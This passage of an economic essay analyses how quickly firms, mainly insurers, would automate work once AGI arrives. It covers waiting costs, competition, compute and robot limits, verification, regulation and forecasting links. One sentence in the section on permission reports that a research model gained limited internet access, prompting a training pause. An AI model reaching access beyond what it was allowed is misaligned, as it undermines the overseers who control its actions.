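New firms might avoid much of the delay because they have no old organisation to convert. Second Thoughts suggests that supporters of rapid change would answer Narayanan and Kapoor this way. Nimble start-ups, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber did with taxi laws, could out-compete cautious firms. The idea has become less hypothetical as AI agents have improved. In an interview with the software company Sana Labs, Mollick said that people had begun to give AI long tasks instead of going back and forth with a chatbot, and to think about organisations built around AI.

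A new insurer of this kind could write its rules down from the start, give AI agents the right access and record every decision. It would skip most of the work in the first three rows of the table. It would still have to prove that its decisions were good and be accountable for them, and it would need capital, a licence and customers. If it began with 0.1% of the market, it would take nine years to reach half by doubling its share every year, or four and a half years by doubling it every six months, and converting an old insurer could easily be quicker.

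Insurers could adopt AI faster by outsourcing claims to a new company built around it, as they already outsource some claims to other companies. The insurer would keep its licence, capital and customers, and would not have to convert its own claims department. It would still have to say exactly what it wanted, which Narayanan and Kapoor note is surprisingly hard for anyone who outsources work.

A company may be slow to automate even after others in its industry have done so. AT&T kept its operators for decades after small independent telephone companies began using automatic switches. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly, while most insurers have rivals, which may push them to automate sooner.

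There is still little evidence on whether firms built around AI take business from older ones. The nearest example is the AI companies. According to Anthropic figures reported by Patel, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26% by August. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures are evidence that an organisation can hand over a large part of its skilled work to AI within months. That pace is probably close to the fastest any firm could manage, and an insurer would take longer, because AI companies made the tools, know their faults, can test much of the work by running code and need permission from few outsiders.

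### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Sarma and colleagues doubt that the dispute can be settled gradually, because today's figures fit both views. They think it may be necessary to see how well more capable systems cope with the obstacles. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is like past technologies.

Researchers could gather some evidence before AGI by following the same job at the same firms through several generations of models. The useful measure would be how long firms take, after buying a model, to let it work without anyone checking each result.

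| What to measure | If ability and labour cause the delay | If organisations and law cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from purchase to unchecked work | Falls sharply with each generation | Stays much the same |
| Length of projects when AI agents do the integration | Falls along with the hours of human labour | Changes little |
| Tasks AI can already do but people don't give it, such as drug refills | Firms hand them over once AI can do the integration | Still with people years later |
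| New and old firms with the same models and rules | Automate at similar times | New firms automate much earlier, unless law is the obstacle |

If new insurers automated claims five years before old ones, it would show that old organisations were slow, which counts against premise 1. But it would also show that AI could reach customers without waiting for those organisations, so automation might still come quickly if the new insurers grew fast enough. If neither kind of firm automated disputed claims, the cause could be either a weak model or a legal barrier. A country with looser rules would then be a better test.

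The length of integration projects may provide the earliest evidence, since coding agents can already do part of the work. An insurer could record how many hours people and agents spend on each project and how long it waits for approval. If human hours fell by 90% and the project still took two years, a shortage of skilled labour would not explain the delay.

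## How expectations of AGI move adoption before and after it arrives

Firms that expect much better AI soon may delay buying today's AI, or they may rush to buy it before their rivals do. Expectations of AGI could therefore slow down or speed up automation years before AGI exists. The four-premise argument for rapid adoption omits these effects because it covers only what AGI could do once it existed.

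### The value of waiting

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers of a new technology care a great deal about how soon a better version will appear and how much better it will be. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found evidence for this among makers of printed circuit boards. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the research, reports that uncertainty about technical progress made these firms less likely to adopt the newest process.

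Waiting can be better even when automating now would make money. Suppose an insurer can automate part of its claims work today for $70 million and save $20 million a year for good. In two years, a better system will cost $50 million and save $60 million a year. The insurer discounts future money at 10% a year, so it values a permanent saving at ten times the annual amount and divides anything two years away by 1.1², or 1.21.

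| Plan | Calculation ($ million) | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt only the present system | 200 − 70 | 130 |
| Wait for the better system | (600 − 50) / 1.21 | 455 |
| Do both | 34.7 − 70 + 454.5 | 419 |
| Do both, if the early work makes the better system free to install | 34.7 − 70 + 600 / 1.21 | 461 |

The present system would save only $34.7 million before the insurer replaced it, about half of its $70 million cost. The insurer therefore waits, unless today's integration work will still be useful later. If it spends part of the $70 million on cleaning up its files and connecting its software, the better system may need little further work. Starting now is worthwhile only if the early work covers about 85% of the later installation cost.

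If none of the work carries over, waiting is worthwhile only if the better system will arrive before the present one pays for itself, which takes about four and a half years in this example. An insurer that expects the better system in ten years should automate now, but if a new forecast convinces it that the system is two years away, it should stop and wait. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner can therefore slow the adoption of current AI.

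Waiting can make sense for the insurer even if it isn't sure that the better system is coming. Suppose the insurer will learn in two years whether that system exists, and will install the present one then if it doesn't. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of the better system is above about 39%.

Expecting AGI gives firms little reason to delay buying cheap AI tools, because a subscription that pays for itself in a month is worth buying whatever comes next. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives. Large firms in a follow-up sample expected to spend 55% of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and 31% on developing their own systems. If they expected AGI soon, they would have the most reason to postpone developing their own systems.

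In a 1984 model by Balcer and Lippman, a firm knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better one will arrive. Hoppe reports that in this model, the announcement of a new discovery can lead the firm to delay adopting what is already available. Something similar may have happened in steel. The basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, dates from 1949, but the first major American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. One later model suggests that producers were waiting for the furnace to improve.

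Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, calls the same effect in AI the "AI waiting paradox". Better expected models make AI more valuable to a firm but can make installing today's version less attractive. Tewari, who invests in AI companies, adds the option of a pilot, a limited trial that earns little but lets the firm learn how to use AI. The best choice depends on how much of any later improvement an installed system could absorb without a rebuild. In one illustration, if the system can absorb 20% of the improvement, installing it now loses money, waiting is worth almost nothing, and a pilot is best. If it can absorb 80%, installing it now is best by a wide margin.

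A pilot is only worth its cost if its lessons still apply after the firm changes models. An insurer that learned which claims need human judgement could use that knowledge with any AI, while skill with one product's menus might be useless a year later. Some firms with many pilots and few finished projects may be preparing sensibly for a better system, even though this can look like failure in adoption statistics.

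Once the better system arrives, the insurers that postponed investing would all buy it at the same time, provided they believed that it worked. AI would presumably keep improving after AGI, but the better system in the example pays for itself within a year, so insurers would have no reason to wait a year or more for its successor.

### Rivals

Competition can push a firm to adopt a technology earlier than it would like. In economist Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, two firms face a technology that gets cheaper to install over time, and whoever adopts it first takes business from the other. If the firms fix their dates in advance, one adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early one earns more. In Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 analysis, neither firm can commit to a date, so each tries to adopt just before the other. This brings the first adoption forward until going first is worth no more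 than going second.

Even mild competition could change the insurer's decision. Waiting is worth only $35 million more than doing both, so the insurer should automate now if it would otherwise lose more than about $20 million a year in business to a rival.

Rivalry can also slow adoption, because a firm can wait for its competitor to find out whether the technology works. In one of Hoppe's models, two firms race to adopt if they think the technology will probably succeed, but each prefers to go second if they doubt it. A small rise in confidence can therefore turn waiting into a race. A convincing demonstration of AGI could start such a race among insurers that had spent years waiting for each other to adopt, even if the system on sale had hardly changed.

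The evidence on whether competition speeds adoption is thin. American newspapers began buying offset presses, a new printing technology, in the 1960s. David Genesove found that where one of a town's two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy one. This fits the idea that competition speeds adoption, but a town that had lost a paper may also have been a poor place to invest. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that rivals' choices affected adoption. Rushing is also risky for firms that launch new products, as almost half of the pioneers across 50 markets did not survive.

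In another model that Hoppe reviews, regulation of prices and entry can weaken the race to adopt because a firm gains less by getting ahead. Competition may therefore speed up adoption more at a software company than at an insurer or a hospital.

### What firms have done in anticipation

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show firms delaying, spending money and cutting jobs because of what they expect from AI. The questions are about AI in general, so these expectations include the next version of current tools as well as AGI.

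More than 40% of the firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues did not invest in AI in 2025. Of these, 42% considered the technology too immature, and 33% were uncertain what it could do. Only 4% mentioned restrictions on its use. These answers are consistent with firms waiting for better AI, though a firm can think AI is immature without having any view of its future. Tewari cites more direct evidence from Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT came out. They attribute this to uncertainty and the value of waiting.

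Other firms are spending ahead of results. Finance executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. They expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, and the share of firms investing in AI to rise from 59% to 85%. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives see are more of a wish than a realised fact. The paper itself attributes the gap to the time revenue takes to catch up with better work. If so, these firms have invested early but not too much.

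Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, an essay that quotes the results, 39% had made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large cuts, and another 29% were hiring less.

This is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau survey described earlier, in which only 2% of American firms said AI had reduced their employment. Most firms in the Census survey are small, and a company that cut staff in anticipation of AI might not attribute the cuts to it, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

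Executives have overestimated how often AI would reduce their own workforces. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%. Firms predicted their use of AI much more accurately, perhaps because it is easier to plan to buy a tool than to plan to work with fewer people.

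The answers also depend on the question. In a KPMG survey, 9% of the chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected it to make them hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports a Mercer survey in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years. Both results could be true, because "at least some" includes even one job cut.

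Firms may also exaggerate the role of AI in the cuts they make. In a survey reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money troubles. According to CFO Brew, the research firm Gartner found that 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 13% in the second half had any connection with AI. In most of those cases, the company was cutting older lines of business to spend more on AI. Gartner also found that some companies had paused hiring because they expected AI to make their staff more productive.

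Expectations probably matter most in hiring, since a firm can leave a post empty and fill it later if AI disappoints. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms adopting AI coding tools hired fewer junior people for coding-heavy jobs, but as many experienced people as before. According to the paper, firms may have been reacting partly to gains they expected but had not yet seen. In *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), nearly two thirds of managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over two years, but among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners.

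### Forecasts that change what they predict

Predictions about AI affect the money and effort that go into it, an effect Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talented people, which may bring AGI closer, and pessimistic ones may do the opposite. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies began to plan around it, and any company that fell behind that pace expected to lose to those that kept up.

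A forecast of early AGI can speed up AI development while delaying adoption. Investors put more money into laboratories and data centres, which may bring AGI forward, while a customer such as an insurer postpones automating its claims processing. AGI would then arrive sooner, but in an economy that had automated less than it otherwise would have.

Forecasts of AGI can also change how much it costs to run after it arrives. During the dot-com boom, companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Many of the backers never made a profit, but the fibre made later internet access much cheaper, according to Duke University. If investors build too many data centres because they expect AGI in 2028 and it arrives in 2032, they may lose money but make AGI cheaper to run. Much of the benefit would depend on how long the equipment stayed useful, and computer chips go out of date faster than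 fibre.

Announcements affect borrowing costs too. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, compared American companies before and after the release of ChatGPT. Companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI paid relatively more to borrow, by about 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Their share prices rose at the same time. The researchers explain that AI gave these companies an opportunity to reorganise their workforce, with an unknown chance of success. Shareholders would keep most of the gains, while lenders would share the losses if it went badly.

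Later model launches had a similar effect, and none of this required the companies to have adopted any AI. But the effect is small. On a $70 million loan, 0.08 percentage points is $56,000 a year in interest, which would hardly decide whether an insurer automated its claims processing.

Employers that cut hiring because they expect AI to replace workers can become more dependent on AI as a result. An insurer that stops training adjusters, for example, will have fewer experienced ones in five years. If the AI is still not good enough by then, the insurer will have to start hiring beginners again, probably at higher pay.

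### Dating an effect from the crossing

Expectations make it risky to measure the effect of AGI by comparing adoption just before and just after it arrives. Suppose 10 insurers a year would automate their claims if nobody expected AGI. The table shows how many would do so if AGI arrived at the start of 2030 and changed only the timing of automation.

| What insurers do | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
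|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore AGI until it arrives | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Half wait for AGI | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Some rush to beat their rivals | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

If half of the insurers wait for AGI before automating, the number automating per year rises from 5 to 20 when AGI arrives in 2030, but the total by the end of that year is no higher than if nobody had expected AGI. If they rush to automate before AGI arrives, the number falls from 15 to zero in 2030, and AGI seems to have prevented adoption. Now suppose AGI also persuades 10 more insurers to automate in 2030. The number then rises from 5 to 30 if the others have been waiting and falls from 15 to 10 if they have been rushing, although AGI's true effect is 10 more insurers in both cases.

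A technology may also affect employment before it arrives, because employers act on what they expect. This could partly explain why young programmers' employment began to fall before coding agents were on sale. Measuring the effect of coding agents only from their release would miss any jobs that firms cut in advance. A false announcement of AGI could also change hiring and investment.

Economists can sometimes avoid these problems by starting from the day the news came out. That works fairly well for ChatGPT, because few firms had planned for it. Gandhi and colleagues checked that the borrowing costs of more and less exposed companies had not been diverging before its release. AGI will probably not have such a clear date, since firms have been hearing for some time that it is a few years away.

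A better comparison would track total adoption from several years before AGI arrives to several years after, and compare firms that expected AGI soon with similar firms that did not. Researchers could identify these firms by asking managers in surveys when they expect much better AI and whether they are delaying projects until then.

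## What could limit or delay deployment after the threshold

Companies might not be able to buy access to AGI as soon as a laboratory announces it. The laboratory might have too few chips to serve everyone, or a government might block the release. A building firm would also have to wait for robots for physical work.

### Computing power

An AI system uses chip capacity while it works, so the supply of chips limits how many AI workers can run at once. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI's models could produce roughly 19 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so by this measure the chips could do the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000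 and a million tokens for programming tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave Epoch AI a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on all the chips that the industry can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model running at once. Agents can work nights and weekends, so they could supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

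Customers could hire far fewer than that, because data centres take time to build and laboratories use many of their chips for research. If a fifth of the computing served paying customers, which Li and Bye treat as a cautious assumption, the range would fall to 28 to 140 million full-time workers worldwide. The first AGI might also need more computing per hour of work than today's models. On these figures, there would be enough chips for insurers to automate claims, but possibly not for every office in the world to automate at once.

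Memory is the tightest part of the supply. A model keeps what it has read in fast memory close to the processor, so an agent working from long files needs much more memory than a chatbot answering a short question. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. An AI adjuster that reread a long claim file at every step would therefore be expensive to run. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents are mostly rereading what they have already seen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Downing counts 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people.

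Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the 2025 supply of high-bandwidth memory, which these chips need. AI companies therefore cannot get much more of it by outbidding other buyers. Ordinary memory has become scarce too. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all available memory capacity (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*).

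In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grew 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* has since reported that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, still well short of tenfold. The demand figures are rough, but chip rental prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

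High prices should lead to more chip factories, but slowly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, the host and his guest, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that about $6 billion invested in chip factories yields enough chips every year for a gigawatt of computing, and that each gigawatt earns AI companies about $100 billion a year. Yet the machines that print advanced chips need mirrors from Carl Zeiss, which has only recently accepted that it must make enough for 100 machines a year by 2030. Dylan Patel thinks it should plan for more, but says news of demand takes a long time to reach companies so far down the supply chain.

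The largest AI companies have partly avoided this limit by taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of it, they could keep quadrupling their computing each year only if spending on chips and data centres more than doubled annually from about $1 trillion. That would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

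The shortage would raise the price customers pay for computing. In the earlier example, AI could settle a claim for $5 of computing, while an adjuster cost $25. If scarcity raised the computing cost per claim to $15, the insurer would still use AI. At $30, it would go back to adjusters because AI would no longer meet the economic threshold.

### Chips for customers or for research

A laboratory with AGI might use more of its chips for research, leaving fewer to serve users. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An AI that could do research would make each research chip more productive, and a laboratory racing a rival might prefer to improve its next model than to process insurance claims for customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicts that the leading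 laboratory will shift its computing this way. In that forecast, running a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed takes only 6% of the laboratory's computing, but their experiments could use much more.

But laboratories also need revenue from customers to pay for new chips. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt of computing that costs $10 to $15 million, and that such profits can go into training. Each extra AI researcher may also add less than the last. Phil Trammell argues in a report summarised by Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI researchers and combining the results could hold back progress. If extra researchers add little, a laboratory would do better to rent them to customers such as insurers.

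The best reason to expect the shortage to be brief is that AI keeps getting cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a claim that cost $30 to settle would cost about $2.30 a year later, though office work may not get cheaper as fast as answering test questions.

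Better software has allowed the same chips to run over three times as many models each year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. AGI could speed up this progress. The article cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, that AI doing AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one. Ten million digital workers would then become about 270 million within a year, without any new chips. The laboratory would first have to use some of its chips for research, so customers might wait longer for AGI and then be able to buy a great deal of it.

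### Robots and factories

A building firm needs robots as well as chips to automate its physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Production of robotic arms was much higher, at about 570,000, but at its recent pace it takes eight years to double.

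Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Robot makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. A new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although a Western company can convert a car plant in six to ten months. The makers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids.

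By one estimate, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and ten million robots working day and night would supply the hours of only about 42 million full-time workers. If factories made 10 million in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total built would pass 500 million in 2036, more than eight years after robots became capable enough.

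These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform physical production, expects AI to manage the expansion much better than they would. It argues that AI could first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

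Before a building firm had any robots, AI could help it plan deliveries, spot mistakes through a phone camera and talk beginners through skilled jobs. A tenfold gain still seems high, partly because concrete would still take days to harden. Annual doubling of the number of robots would also matter only once there were many robots to build more. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, despite urgent need and enormous government funding.

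The shortage of robots hardly affects the diffusion gap, which covers only knowledge work. It matters much more to forecasts of when machines will be able to do every job.

### Checking and liability

In office work, people may not have enough time to check results even if chips are plentiful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the transition to AGI as a race between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verification is much harder to reduce because it depends on human time and experience.

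Suppose an insurance adjuster costs a dollar a minute and takes 25 minutes to settle a claim by hand, or 10 minutes to check one that AI has settled. Even if the AI were free, each claim would still cost $10 to check. An adjuster could handle two and a half times as many claims as before, and a more intelligent AI would not raise that number as long as the insurer checked every claim.

An insurer that uses AI to handle claims might stop checking for mistakes as the AI improves. Suppose each mistake costs the insurer $2,000 on average, and a $10 check catches every mistake. If the AI makes a mistake in one of every 100 claims, checking saves an average of $20 per claim. If the rate falls to one in 250, checking saves only $8, so the insurer does better without it. But if each mistake also costs the policyholder $3,000 that the insurer never repays, their combined loss without checking averages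 $20 per claim, and the check is still worth making. Catalini and colleagues warn that as AI outpaces human oversight, individual firms can find it rational to deploy unverified systems even though this puts the wider economy at risk.

A shortage of people to check AI's work delays automation mainly where firms have to pay for their mistakes or the law requires a check. An insurer, for example, would check more claims and automate more slowly under stricter liability. If liability were weaker, it might automate quickly and leave its customers with the losses.

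AI could also do much of the checking. If a second model referred only the most doubtful 5% of claims to an adjuster, the average human cost per claim would fall from $10 to 50 cents. The two models might share faults, but the insurer could look for these in a random sample, which would not need to grow with the number of claims. Sampling would miss some mistakes, and the insurer would have to repeat it whenever the model changed, but verification would be much less of a bottleneck than if the insurer checked every result.

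Firms that use AGI will still need people who know what a correct decision looks like. Catalini and colleagues expect such people to become scarcer as AI takes over the work that trains beginners, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". It would take years to develop, so it seems more likely to affect how safely firms use AGI than how soon they start.

### Permission

Some laws restrict who may do a job, regardless of ability. A model that diagnosed every illness correctly would still not have a doctor's licence. A hospital could automate most of the work by having a licensed doctor approve the model's prescriptions, perhaps a hundred an hour, until a court or regulator decided that such quick approval was not enough. Legislators could also change the law, and might be more willing to once AI was clearly better than doctors.

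Self-driving taxis show how long it can take to get permission to deploy a technology. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2025 New York City gave it a permit to test its cars there, but only with a trained person behind the wheel, as state law required. Regulation caused only part of that five-year gap, since Waymo also had to prepare its cars for busier cities. But permission to drive in one state did not carry over to another, and improving the cars could not change that by itself.

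In 2026, the US government restricted some AI models because they were so capable. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Binder attributes the control on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, to its hacking abilities. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

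An AI company may also pause its own work. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. A pause like this delays the next model, so it could postpone AGI as well as its deployment.

These delays lasted weeks, while firms often take years to adopt a technology. But even a short withdrawal could have lasting effects. An insurer that relied on Claude Fable 5 for all its claims would have been unable to settle them for 19 days unless it had kept enough adjusters or a second model. If insurers expect more withdrawals, they will pay for a backup and save less by automating. Governments might also react much more strongly to AGI than they did to Fable 5.

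AGI could therefore delay automation as well as speed it up. In the earlier example, AGI cut the time an insurer needed to automate its claims from 26 months to 12. If a government delayed the deployment of AGI by 20 months, an insurer that waited for it would finish after 32 months, six months later than if it had used the weaker AI. An insurer that did not wait would not be delayed, unless the government responded to AGI with rules that also covered weaker models, which would slow down even firms that never planned to use AGI.

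Restrictions on release can also make it harder for a laboratory to get chips. Dylan Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that when laboratories hold back their best models, they earn less from each megawatt, so they cannot outbid others for as much new computing. He also argued that regulation slows American laboratories more than it slows Chinese developers of open models. If so, some customers would switch to a somewhat weaker model they could run on their own chips, and the restrictions would delay automation by less than they delayed AGI.

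### Which limits better AI could ease

| Limit | Effect of more capable AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for each task | Eases it quickly | Better software gets more work out of each chip |
| Supply of chips, memory and robots | Eases it slowly | AI can help design factories, but building them takes time |
| Human checking | Eases it for some work | AI can check results, but people still need evidence that it does so reliably |
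| Liability and licences | Cannot remove them | Courts and legislators decide who may act and who pays for mistakes |
| Laboratories keeping chips for research | May make it worse | Better AI researchers make each chip more valuable in research |
| Controls on release | May make them stricter | Better AI can also be more dangerous |

Most of these limits can apply at the same time, so a two-year chip shortage would add no delay for a hospital that needs five years to get a licensing law changed. The same shortage could cause most of the delay for an insurer that already has permission to use AI.

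## What it means to link two events in a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 31% chance that AGI will exist by 2035 and a 25% chance that machines will settle most insurance claims by then. These numbers are compatible with AGI causing the automation, with AGI preventing it, and with the two being unrelated. If the forecaster's estimate of the chance of automation given that AGI arrives differs from 25%, the two events are coupled, meaning that news of one should change the estimate for the other. But this third number doesn't show why they are coupled, and the reason matters to anyone who hopes to speed up or slow down automation.

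### Four kinds of link

Some links are logical, because they follow from the definitions. An insurer cannot use AI for a task that AI is unable to do, so the share of work that AI does can never exceed the share it could do. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AI will do all office work by 2040 must give at least a 40% chance that AI will be able to do all of it by then. A logical link fixes the order of two events but not the time between them.

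Two events may have no logical link even when they seem to. The diffusion gap, for example, could be negative. If AI could do only 60% of knowledge-work jobs but firms adopted it very widely, it could be doing half of all such jobs before it was able to do 90% of them, which is when the gap starts.

A link is causal if AGI itself changes how fast firms automate, for example by handling its own integration into their operations. Two events have a common cause if a third factor makes both more likely. Cheaper chips, for instance, might bring AGI sooner and also make weaker models worth buying for automation. In a feedback link, each event affects the other. Automation earns money for AI companies, which they spend on building more capable AI.

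These links have different implications for a government that delays AGI by five years in the hope of delaying job losses.

| Link | What happens to automation |
|---|---|
| Logical | Any automation that requires AGI has to wait for it |
| Causal | Firms automate more slowly during the five years |
| Common cause | Nothing, since the third factor is still at work |
| Feedback | Firms automate more slowly, and AI companies then have less to spend on research |

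### If AGI raises the rate of automation

A causal link is easiest to express as a change in a hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that insurers automate their claims at a rate of 4% a year before AGI and 20% a year after it, counting only those that have not yet done so. If the rates apply continuously, the share of insurers that have automated after $a$ years without AGI and $b$ years with it is

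$$1 - e^{-(0.04a + 0.20b)}$$

| When AGI arrives | Share automated by year 10 |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 84% |
| Year 5 | 70% |
| Year 9 | 43% |
| Not within ten years | 33% |

In this example, AGI makes automation five times as fast, but if it arrives in year 9, it adds only ten percentage points to the share of insurers that have automated by year 10. Someone could therefore believe that AGI has a very strong effect and still forecast little extra automation by a particular date. Delaying its release would also reduce the extra automation by that date. If AGI arrived in year 5 and a government kept it off the market for two years, 59% of insurers would have automated by year 10.

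If there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives in year 5 and a 50% chance that it doesn't arrive at all, the forecast is the average of 70% and 33%, or 51%. Averaging the rates instead, and using 12% a year from year 5 onwards, gives 55%. This is too high because it ignores the fact that the high rate applies to a smaller group of insurers than the low rate. By year 8, only 45% of insurers have still to automate if AGI arrived, compared with 73% if it didn't.

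The formula also leaves out the effects of expecting AGI, which could push the early rate below or above 4%.

### If a third factor drives both

Now suppose that AGI has no effect on automation. AI progress is either fast, with a probability of 0.3, or slow. AGI arrives by 2035 with a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Insurers automate most claims by 2035 with a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. These last two probabilities are the same whether or not AGI arrives, because insurers use cheaper and weaker models. The table shows what would happen on average in 1,000 such futures.

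| Progress | Futures with AGI | Of these, automated | Futures without AGI | Of these, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 240 | 144 | 60 | 36 |
| Slow | 70 | 7 | 630 | 63 |
| Total | 310 | 151 | 690 | 99 |

Insurers automate in 49% of the futures with AGI and 14% of those without it, although AGI causes none of the automation. News that AGI had arrived would be strong evidence of fast progress, and fast progress leads to automation.

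If a government prevented AGI in all 1,000 futures and changed nothing else, insurers would still automate in 250 of them. AGI therefore has no causal effect on automation here, even though the conditional probabilities differ by 35 percentage points. A government deciding whether to delay AGI needs to know the causal effect, but someone who only has to prepare for automation, such as an adjuster deciding whether to retrain, can use the conditional probabilities.

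The same problem affects prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all bets if the condition isn't met. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight describes a 2022 market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. The same prices could arise because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes, or because declaring one might reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and so more likely to do other dangerous things, such as sending tanks.

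One remedy is to compare fast futures only with other fast futures. In the table, insurers automate in 60% of fast futures with AGI and 60% of those without it, so the apparent effect disappears. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an essay on using such markets to make decisions, shows how to do this with a separate market for each combination of the condition and the common cause, but notes that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of possible causes. Choosing what to hold constant is also hard. Comparing only futures in which AI companies earn the same revenue, for example, might hide part of AGI's real effect, since AGI could affect automation by raising that revenue.

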